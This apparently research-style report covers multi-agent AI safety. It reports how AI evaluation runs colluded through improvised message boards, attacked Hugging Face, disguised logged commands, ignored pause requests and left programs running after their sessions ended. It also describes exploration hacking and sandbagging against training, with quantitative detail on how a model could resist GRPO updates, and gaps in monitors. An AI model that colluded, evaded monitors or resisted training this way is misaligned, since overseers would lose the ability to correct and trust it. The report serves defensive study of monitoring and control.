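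The investigators didn't check the labels in detail. The model also labeled the main motive for joining as understanding the scorer in about 60% of the runs and finding solutions or records of other attempts in about 30%, but Wijk and colleagues consider those two motives hard to separate. Runs that joined at other times may have had different reasons. Even if the labels are right, 97 runs could give the same reason because they were copies of one model or because they faced the same problem.

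### The German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported a similar case on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. According to Reuters, they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* describes how the agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks and shared test answers. The number of runs may be different, since one run could use several names. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the runs were working on some kind of web research test.

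OpenAI has accepted that its agents were responsible, saying in a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". A company spokesperson told Reuters that the case was unrelated to Hugging Face. Volunteers soon found likely agent activity on other sites. The following week, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and that nobody had traced the activity on most of the other sites to any company. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they believed the agents on the newly found sites were a separate group from those in the Hugging Face attack, partly because the agents on the new sites had permission to use the web.

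The wiki posts are weaker evidence about motives because outsiders can't read the private reasoning behind them. But they show that runs also built a message board during a different kind of test and through a different channel.

### Sameness, the obstacle, the channel and training

The obstacle the runs shared best explains which of them joined the board. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Identical weights were not enough to make a run join, since at most about 6% of the runs OpenAI launched did. Runs with larger reasoning budgets also joined more often, probably because they had longer to search for alternatives.

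The software store let the runs communicate, but that doesn't explain why they used it to cooperate. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the store, erasing the messages earlier runs had left. New runs built another board within two days. They had no old messages to copy, so either they worked out the idea again or training had prepared them for it.

OpenAI's report supports the second explanation. The company had trained the internal model to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, runs used improvised channels when that tool was off, and training reinforced the behavior. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly steady, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The runs may therefore have shared a history in their weights instead of their contexts. But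 OpenAI's evidence comes from trends during training and doesn't include a comparison with a similar model that never learned to collaborate.

Being copies made cooperation easier because the runs understood each other's terse messages and tended to accept the same arguments. But the runs came from two models, and Wijk and colleagues mention improvised boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. The 95% share doesn't show that the internal model was more inclined to join than GPT-5.6 Sol, since that share depends on how many runs of each OpenAI launched. Collaboration training is a more likely explanation for the runs' generosity than sameness alone. To separate the two, researchers could give unsolvable tasks and an approved channel to copies of one model, to a mixture of models, and to copies trained without collaboration. They could then compare how often runs in each group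 help others when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

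## Can the attempts sampled in reinforcement learning coordinate to resist training?

The runs that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through messages. The attempts in a rollout group can't exchange messages, but they share a prompt and weights, and the training software compares their results before it changes those weights. If every attempt avoids some behavior, the software has no example of it to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning in order to influence the outcome. A model might do this to hide a dangerous skill from evaluators, or to keep a habit that its developer wants to remove.

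### From rewards to updates

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each step, the model writes $N$ separate attempts at one prompt, and a checker scores them, often with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\mu$ for the group's average reward and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, each attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

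The software then changes the weights to make text from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and text from attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how far one batch can shift the probabilities, and many versions also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model. The updated model then makes new attempts.

Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}/16$, or about 0.24. The success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.87, and each failure gets −0.26.

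The size of the whole update also depends on how evenly the group splits. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average change to the weights that would make a successful attempt more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for a failed one.

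| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | None | 0 |

A silent group, in which every attempt earns the same reward and the software has nothing to reinforce, is weak evidence of resistance. Such groups are common in ordinary training because some problems are too hard for the model and others too easy. Using recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be silent.

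### How reliable resistance has to be

Suppose a model avoids a behavior that would earn a reward, but each attempt slips into it with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that a group contains at least one slip is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If each of 16 attempts has a 1% chance of slipping, the chance that at least one slips is 15%. A lone slip gets an advantage of 3.87, so training makes the avoided behavior more likely. For an even chance of getting through 1,000 such groups without a slip, the model could slip only about once in 23,000 attempts.

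A single slip needn't end the resistance, though, because one update may be small. In the simplest version of Bay and Yearick's model, where one number controls the chance of success, the average push toward the rewarded behavior is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N-1}$ when slips are rare. The push strengthens as slips become more frequent, so recovery starts slowly and speeds up. An AI model that slips once in 10,000 attempts would take roughly 100 times as many groups to stop resisting as one that slips once in 100.

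Real training might work faster if reinforcing one slip also weakened other kinds of avoidance. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) describes a possible cascade, in which each correction leads the model to try more of what it was avoiding. Its evidence comes from models trained to perform poorly unless a prompt contained a password. Reinforcement learning recovered their skills reasonably efficiently, but not fast enough to suggest a rapid cascade. Those models probably didn't know they were hiding anything, so a deliberately resistant model might respond differently.

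Resistance is harder when scoring gives partial credit. If 15 attempts pass 20% of a program's tests and one passes 25%, that one still gets an advantage of 3.87, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with deliberate bugs would therefore all have to pass the same share of the tests to avoid producing a training signal. Jang and colleagues found resistance harder to sustain on programming tasks with several tests than on multiple-choice questions.

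### Coordination or consistency

This calculation doesn't require the attempts to have information about one another. They are independent given the prompt, so the chance that all 16 avoid a behavior is the chance that one policy avoids it 16 times in a row. A model with a strong enough habit of avoiding the behavior would produce groups in which no attempt shows it, even without information that attempts are sampled in groups.

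The attempts wouldn't need to bargain either. An advantage is a number that determines how training uses an attempt's text, not a prize the attempt receives. If the model aims to keep its weights unchanged, all its attempts share that aim, and none gains by defecting. An attempt that expected the other 15 to fail would have a strong reason to succeed only if each attempt wanted a high advantage for itself.

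The attempts are better described as one agent acting consistently when everything relevant to the choice is in the prompt. This description fits less well on long tasks, where each attempt collects different tool results. One attempt may judge that a case falls under the behavior to avoid while another judges that it doesn't, and their rewards then differ. To prevent this without communicating, they would all need to draw the boundary in the same place, which is a focal-point problem.

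A researcher could look for coordination by telling the model in each attempt that its group has 4 or 64 members, and changing nothing else. The stated size might matter if each attempt adjusts its behavior to what it expects from the others, but it should make little difference if the attempts are repeating a habit.

### Forks in the middle of an attempt

When attempts share a longer prefix, comparing them can fail to reveal a slip. Suppose an early choice determines whether an attempt slips, and the model chooses the option that leads to a slip 1% of the time. If 16 attempts fork at the prompt, there is a 15% chance that some slip and others don't. If all 16 fork after the choice, either all of them slip or none does, so comparing them never shows a difference.

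Tree-structured training usually avoids this extreme by starting several attempts separately. In the 12-leaf tree from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, if the early choice comes before the forks, there is a 3.9% chance that at least one of the four initial attempts makes it, compared with 11.4% for 12 separate attempts. When one initial attempt makes the choice, all three of its leaves succeed. Comparing those leaves with one another doesn't reinforce the choice, but comparing them with the rest of the tree does.

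Methods differ in how they treat the text that attempts share. *Z-1* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes a version of GRPO in which the whole group shares one prefix. Training can't compare attempts over that prefix because they all contain it. *Z-1* instead adds earlier forks, so that stretches shared by only part of the group can still receive different signals. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) compares siblings at each fork and passes the result back to earlier steps, with a setting that controls how quickly the credit fades. If all the siblings at a fork earn the same reward, there is nothing to pass back from that fork.

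Where the forks are placed therefore matters for finding avoided behavior as well as for ordinary learning. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* interrupts a finished attempt at up to 16 points, asks for the final answer at each, and forks just before the step that changed the answer most. In one example with ten forks, this captured 3.6 times as much change in the chance of success as forking where the wording was least predictable, which put six of the ten forks where success was already certain. If a resistant model made its decision in an identifiable step, a fork before that step would let sibling attempts decide again. The model could waste a fork by giving a misleading answer when interrupted, but rewards would still depend on the siblings' checked results.

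### Models trained to resist

To test whether a model can resist training at all, Jang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B to do badly on chosen tasks, which they call locking. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded good performance. Resistance counted as successful if the locked model's results stayed low while the same training improved a comparison model.

The first task, KernelBench, involves writing programs for graphics processors. A model given only an instruction to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while the locked model stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps.

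Jang and colleagues compared two kinds of locking on multiple-choice biosecurity questions. One model deliberately chose wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% during later training. The other followed a fixed rule unrelated to the question's subject, and its accuracy stayed at 25%, the level of random guessing, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first model.

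The proposed explanation is that a fixed rule produces the same answer in every attempt, and therefore equal rewards. If lapses from the rule were spread evenly, this couldn't be the whole reason, because 83% of groups of eight would contain at least one lapse, and some lapses would be correct answers. If the lapses were concentrated on particular questions, more groups would have equal rewards.

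*Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities* (Braun, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same model, suggests another reason. The model has to recognize the right answer to choose a wrong one deliberately, but not to follow a rule that ignores the subject. Increasing the group size from four to eight sped up recovery overall, but the rule-following model's resistance broke in only one case, after about 500 steps. The experiments don't show how much of the resistance came from equal rewards and how much from the model not working out the answer.

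Jang and colleagues also trained models to underperform only when a prompt contained a cue suggesting a safety evaluation. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, one such model passed about 65% of test cases without the cue, as it had before locking, and about 20% with it. Further reinforcement learning barely changed performance with the cue after strong locking, but raised it to two or three times its starting level after weaker locking.

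In a biosecurity test with a search tool, the locked model improved without the cue and got worse with it, but learned to search more often in both cases. The reward gave some credit for correct tool use, so training could reinforce differences between attempts without reinforcing accurate answers. A group of attempts can therefore produce an update that leaves the resistance in place.

Researchers trained all these models to resist. The experiments show that a policy can withstand this kind of training, but not that ordinary training produces such a policy or that a model would choose one.

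### Detecting and reversing the trained behavior

The locked models were easy to catch. They often wrote in their private reasoning about underperforming. Another model that read only their programs and short justifications could also distinguish them from smaller models that were genuinely less able.

Adding random noise to the locked model's trained weights steadily reduced its programming accuracy when the cue was absent, but moderate noise temporarily improved accuracy when the cue was present. The noise seems to have disrupted the locking before it destroyed the underlying skill.

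Training on examples of good work reversed the behavior quickly, because the model doesn't have to find good answers itself. In the biosecurity test with the search tool, ten steps of this training raised accuracy from 80% to 98% when the cue was present, matching the comparison model. On BigCodeBench, recovery took about 80 to 100 steps with quality-filtered examples from a smaller model.

Jang and colleagues point out a limit to that remedy. Developers often use reinforcement learning because they lack good examples of the skill they want. The detection results may not carry over to models that hide their reasoning. All the locked models came from one family, had 14 billion parameters and were trained with one implementation of GRPO.

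### What unmodified models did

Jang and colleagues separately tested existing models without any locking. They told the models that they were in reinforcement learning and that showing a dangerous skill would lead to shutdown or retraining. When given the least information, most models answered honestly or withheld answers for safety reasons. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a way to underperform, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

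In another version, 12 models had to find the information in files while answering virology questions. A judge model classified 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about the training but didn't act on that reasoning. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models can reason about resisting but don't do so spontaneously. Even with the least information, the models were told about their training, so 17.9% isn't an estimate of how often they would resist in normal use.

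The earlier study, by Braun and colleagues, found such reasoning in about 10% of trials. They placed models in a fictional military project that conflicted with the models' goals, with files explaining that poor performance could delay deployment. This result also comes from a situation designed to give models a motive to perform poorly.

Neither test changed any weights, so they measured models' willingness to underperform, not their success in resisting training. Occasional underperformance would probably not be enough to resist it. If a model underperformed in a random fifth of its attempts, 97% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one underperforming attempt, but almost all of those groups would also contain honest ones. Training could then compare the two and would favor the honest attempts whenever they scored higher. The named models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates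 measured in these tests may not apply to current models.

### Debaters with the same weights

Runs have a clearer opportunity to coordinate in debate training, where two AI debaters argue about a question and a judge decides who did better. The debaters respond to each other before either gets a reward, so copies that both wanted to keep a secret could agree not to expose each other.

In one of two posts from September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe an experiment with two debaters running on the same weights. They first trained the model to give wrong answers on every subject. Then, during reinforcement learning, they instructed both debaters to keep giving wrong answers only on health questions. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health questions than on other subjects, which at first looked like successful collusion.

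But the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on other subjects, and the judges noticed and penalized their attempts to underperform. The underperformance persisted mainly because health questions made up only about 14% of the training and, with the instruction present, improvement on other subjects barely carried over to them. When Brown and colleagues raised the share to half, performance on health and other questions recovered at the same rate. Without the instruction, training on other subjects alone improved the health answers almost as much. The underperformance therefore didn't depend on the debaters coordinating effectively or carrying it out well.

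The second post, by Brown and colleagues, sets out five conditions for training to remove a behavior. Training must include situations that prompt the behavior, the model must sometimes depart from it, the departure must change the reward, the change in reward must alter the weights, and what the model learns must extend to other cases. Training fails to meet the fourth condition with a silent group, and it failed to meet the fifth with the debaters.

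Another of their experiments shows that resistance doesn't require silent groups. They took a small model that had learned to accept false claims about health and trained it with a variant of GRPO that penalizes attempts even when the whole group fails. With a perfect judge, the model's detection of such claims rose from 8% to about 74% and was still rising when training ended. A model that hadn't first learned to accept false claims reached about 90%. Recovery was slower with judges that missed some failures.

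Shared weights could still encourage collusion in other settings. Brown and colleagues suggest that copies are likely to share goals, provided they recognize each other as copies and their goals don't come from different prompts. Debate usually discourages collusion because one debater's gain is the other's loss, so a copy that breaks an agreement to collude gets a higher reward.

### Making resistance harder

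Larger groups and more detailed rewards both increase the chance of detecting a slip during training. Developers can also include more situations where they suspect avoidance, as the debate experiment did with health questions. But Brown and colleagues warn that penalizing only the misbehavior a judge can see may teach a model to hide it better.

Redwood Research proposes sampling attempts from several different models and training all of them on the best results. A model could then no longer resist training just by consistently avoiding a behavior, because another model may try it. Suppose one model avoids 20 useful behaviors, and a second model has an independent 90% chance of avoiding each of them. The second model would avoid all 20 only 12% of the time, and the first would be trained on any that the second tried.

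Resistance here would require coordination in the ordinary sense. The models would have to avoid the same behaviors despite having different weights, and keep their choices aligned after each update. Models with similar training might manage this more easily than the example suggests, since their habits wouldn't be independent.

### Rewarding a parent and its subagents together

In a group of attempts at one prompt, each attempt gets its own reward. When a parent run starts subagents, developers often reward the whole job instead. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) describes the standard method, called broadcasting. The software scores the final answer, compares the score with those of other attempts at the same job, and gives the same advantage to the parent and all its subagents. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, every run in that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, including a subagent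 that followed a false lead.

Broadcasting the same reward to the parent and its subagents gives them a common payoff, which makes them a team in the economist's sense, but it also makes individual contributions hard to detect. Suppose good work by one subagent raises a job's chance of success from 40% to 50%. The expected difference in success rates would reach twice its standard error only after about 200 jobs with that good work and 200 without it. A subagent could therefore avoid useful work for a long time without a clear penalty.

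Mosaic keeps the common reward and adds a smaller score for most individual runs. A subagent's score compares the probability the model assigns to the correct answer before the parent delegates the work and after the report arrives. The more that probability rises, the more credit the subagent earns. This separates useful subagents from idle ones, but the score comes from the model being trained, so it isn't an independent check on that model.

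In silent groups where every job fails, Mosaic also slightly penalizes the jobs that used fewer runs than most. This could encourage a model to start more subagents, but it wouldn't directly reinforce a behavior that every job avoided. Similarly, the locked model in the biosecurity test learned to search more without becoming more accurate.

Xu and colleagues tested Mosaic with a 4-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web research questions. The scores below are for answering with subagents.

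| Training | Accuracy | Average number of runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 3.0 |
| GRPO on single runs | 31.9% | 2.1 |
| Broadcasting | 31.4% | 4.4 |
| Mosaic | 32.5% | 3.8 |

The differences between the three trained models are small enough to be due to chance, so joint training had no clear advantage over training on single runs here. Mosaic scored 38.9%, against 35.3% for broadcasting, when one run continued through summaries of its own context.

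Mosaic updates a single set of weights even when it scores the runs separately. Training on one subagent's text can therefore change how the parent and all later subagents behave, although, as the debate experiment showed, the change may not carry over to every situation they face.

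## What should monitoring treat as one unit?

A monitor is a person or an AI model that reads what runs have written and done, looking for harm or broken rules. It can review a single branch, all the branches from one prefix, or all the runs of one model. Many monitors review one conversation at a time, although training software compares attempts in groups.

### Branch, family and model

Suppose the date parser session forks again to tidy up the code. The first branch removes a date check from parser.py because billing.py already checks every date. The second removes the check from billing.py because parser.py already does it. A reviewer who read only one branch would probably approve its change, but once both changes are merged, nothing checks the dates. To find the problem, someone has to read the branches together or test the merged program.

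| Unit of review | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One branch | A harmful act visible in that branch | Work that does harm only in combination |
| One family | Combined effects, and causes in the shared prefix | Coordination with runs from other prefixes |
| All runs of one model | Habits too rare to appear in one family | Links between particular runs, and any other models involved |

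If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, ten unrelated runs have a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one, and a million runs would include about 100.

Other groupings matter too. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks its model Claude to click a button on a website. This might be a test of the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The clicks could come from sessions with no common prefix, so reviewing sessions by family wouldn't connect them. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) found that when misuse was spread over several sessions, reviewing each session separately caught 44.6% of cases, while pooling the evidence by user caught 75%.

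The runs that attacked Hugging Face did not all belong to one family or one model, but they all used the same software store. A monitor therefore needs records that it can regroup by prefix, user, model or shared resource.

### A blind spot common to every branch

Suppose all ten branches of a family misbehave, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the reviewer misses all ten with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

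Now suppose that 30 of those 50 percentage points come from a blind spot common to the whole family. For example, the prefix might describe a forbidden activity as an approved test, and the reviewer might believe it. In 30% of bad families, the reviewer then misses every branch. In the other 70%, it misses each branch independently with probability 2/7, which keeps the overall miss rate at 50%. The chance of catching at least one of the ten is

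$$0.7\left[1-\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^{10}\right] \approx 0.70$$

This is why finding nothing wrong in many branches is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that in 10% of families every branch is bad, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The table shows how likely a family is to be bad after the reviewer has found nothing wrong.

| Branches reviewed, none flagged | Chance the family is bad, independent misses | Chance the family is bad, common blind spot |
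|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3.2% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 3.2% |

Extra branches soon stop adding information, as with effective sample size. A second reviewer with different weaknesses would help more. If it also had a 30% blind spot, independent of the first reviewer's, the two would catch at least one of the ten branches about 91% of the time.

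*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found a blind spot of this kind in two AI reviewers. One read each session separately and initially caught all 26 attacks in the test. The other read the full log of each case and caught 23. Another model then reworded the attacks to get past the first reviewer, which caught only 14 of the new versions. The second caught 13, although the rewording hadn't been aimed at it. Both tended to accept text that made the activity sound authorized. But each caught some attacks that the other missed, and together they caught 19, so narrow and wide views can complement each other even when both reviewers use the same model.

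By contrast, one misbehaving branch can be strong evidence that its siblings will misbehave too. Suppose each branch misbehaves 80% of the time under 1% of prefixes, and 0.1% of the time under the rest. A randomly chosen branch then misbehaves 0.9% of the time. Once one branch has misbehaved, it has an 89% chance of having one of the bad prefixes, and each sibling has a 71% chance of misbehaving. The reviewer should examine the prefix first, because a cause there could affect branches that haven't acted yet.

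If the prefix doesn't explain the behavior, the cause may be in the weights or the surroundings, so investigators also have to search unrelated runs. Fiddler AI's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Is Every AI Team's Cautionary Tale* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and found three cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents.

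### When no agent checks the whole

A group can also do harm when none of its members breaks a rule. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that teams can behave worse than the same model working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why.

In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. Since no software could meet both goals, the researchers could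 compare how a single agent and a team balanced them. Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight coders, all running on one model in separate contexts.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't show how safely a team of its copies will handle another.

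Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could also deal with it. Teams tested the complete software less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix harm they noticed. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for those three behaviors. The model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

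The study also tested several forms of review, in which separate reviewers checked each coder's work, coders checked one another, or the manager checked everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one coder responsible for that safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a safety specification written by the manager. On the sepsis task, it brought teams on every model up to the single-agent range, but on the recommender task one model's teams still fell 8 points short.

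These coders were fresh subagents, and nobody has repeated the experiment with forks. A fork inherits more background, but that might not be enough, because the coders already knew both goals. A directive beginning "Your part is" could narrow a fork's attention in the same way. A monitor should therefore read the branches, test the finished product, and check that some agent or person is responsible for the whole.

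### One agent for everyone, or one each

Srinivasan's teams worked toward a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different users but drew on a shared resource. It compared one coordinator, which received every user's request in a single context, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives results for two Claude models.

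| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic with patient facts spread over several calls, successful bookings | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth setting, group meals and trips, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

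Reading each agent's transcript separately could miss some causes of a group's problems. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 users, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%, and an idle agent's transcript contains no harmful act to flag. But the group's result alone could also mislead. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and episodes with this interference usually scored higher than those without it. A monitor needs to check both the transcripts and the group's result to notice that a group did well by overriding some of its members.

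Some solutions don't require using one agent for everyone. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. In the group bookings, the problem was often timing. The user's request had usually reached the agent that completed the order, but it was in that agent's context at the decisive moment in only 47 to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

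### Recording lineage

A monitor can't review a family of runs without knowing which runs belong to it. Each run needs a record of its own identifier, its parent's identifier, the point of the fork, its directive or brief, its model version and its starting permissions. The record should also show when each message entered the run's context, because Paliskara and colleagues' results show that a receiver may act before reading a message sent to it.

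A login is a poor substitute for a run identifier because several runs can share one login. Anthropic's *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?* explains that a personal agent uses its user's credentials, while an agent shared by a team has its own identity. If a user forks a personal agent ten times, a credential log may show one user instead of ten runs. In OpenAI's research environment, many runs used the same credential for the software store, so the credential alone couldn't show which run had acted. OpenAI removed that credential from new runs in early July.

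The records also have to cover whatever the runs exchange. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging agents' messages and reasoning alongside their outputs, and monitoring images, files and the timing of actions as well as text. Agents shouldn't be able to edit these logs. In about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, runs disguised some of their actions by making a different command appear in the record.

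Tracking lineage also reduces how much a monitor has to read. Suppose ten branches share a 119,000-token prefix and each adds 20,000 tokens. Reading every branch in full takes 1.39 million tokens, while reading the prefix once and then the ten continuations takes 319,000. An AI reviewer could read the prefix, then fork once for each branch. But those forks would all inherit the reviewer's initial judgment of the prefix, so a second reviewer should read the prefix independently.

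### Stopping a whole family

If a monitor finds a dangerous instruction in a prefix, its stop order has to reach every descendant, including subagents that started from a brief. Withdrawing a permission from a parent should also withdraw it from the parent's descendants. The stop order should also cover programs that the runs left behind. In the Hugging Face incident, some runs set up programs that sent information to the message board after the runs had ended.

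Messages between agents can't reliably stop runs. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one run complains that others had ignored its pause requests. Another run had paused because it doubted that an attack was authorized. A different run then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused run continued as if it had received permission. Software should enforce a stop, and only someone with the authority to lift it should be able to.

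OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task. It would be useful to add lineage, so that staff could stop one family of runs without halting unrelated ones. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents can do a lot in that time. In the first three hours of the main message board, runs posted about 200 messages every half hour.

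Stop orders also depend on someone connecting the warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw a run using an improvised message board. On June 27, after a security alert, responders linked another such board to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. The leaders who handled the store's failure on July 5 didn't understand the board's significance.

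OpenAI's monitors of private reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The company now requires them for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the runs breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the behaviors in this incident, so that result may overstate how well it would detect something new. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also includes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

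### Volume, privacy and false alarms

*Clio* (2024) describes a system in which AI assistants look for patterns across millions of conversations, because there are too many messages for people to review manually. But *Classifier context rot* warns that AI monitors perform worse as transcripts get longer, and that tests with short transcripts probably overestimate their performance. A monitor that reads a whole family of forked runs in one context could therefore miss an act it would have noticed in a single branch.

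Selecting the most suspicious material first can help. Azarafrooz tested a third reviewer that read only 50 selected messages from each case. It caught 19 of the 26 reworded attacks, as many as the other two reviewers combined.

Wider review can also expose more private information, because pooling all the runs of a model brings together conversations from people with no connection to one another. Reviewing a family usually adds less exposure, since its branches tend to belong to one user and already share most of their text. For wider patterns, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, which starts by summarizing individual interactions. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* presents this as a way to detect harm while maintaining the company's privacy standards. But a summary can omit the detail that connects two branches. If both removals of the date check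 were summarized as "deleted duplicate code", a reviewer would have no reason to compare them.

If a monitor treats a family of branches as suspect whenever it flags any one of them, it will wrongly suspect larger families more often. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless branches and its errors are independent, it will wrongly suspect 9.6% of harmless families with ten branches and 63% of those with a hundred. If innocent wording in the shared prefix causes the errors, fewer families will be affected, but many branches of an affected family may raise alarms at once. A reviewer shouldn't treat those alarms as separate pieces of evidence.

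Honest teamwork can also look like collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore tests monitors on groups that coordinate honestly in private, and on agents that are told to collude but refuse. Azarafrooz's test included 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks. The session-by-session reviewer wrongly flagged nine of them, the full-log reviewer seven, and the reviewer given 50 selected messages three. With so few cases, the comparison is only rough.

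### Counting incidents

The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but about 700 runs took part in it. Those runs were 58% of the 1,200 on the message board and at most 3.5% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. These figures measure different things, so a report that gives a number or a rate should state what it counts, how many runs had the opportunity to misbehave, and which of those runs shared a prefix or could communicate.

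The choice of unit also affects how certain a rate is. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 families of ten forked runs, and all ten runs in one family misbehave. The rate is 0.1% whether the developer counts runs or families. Treating the ten runs as independent cases gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Treating them as one case, which is more accurate if they all followed the same bad prefix, gives an interval of about 0.003% to 0.56%.
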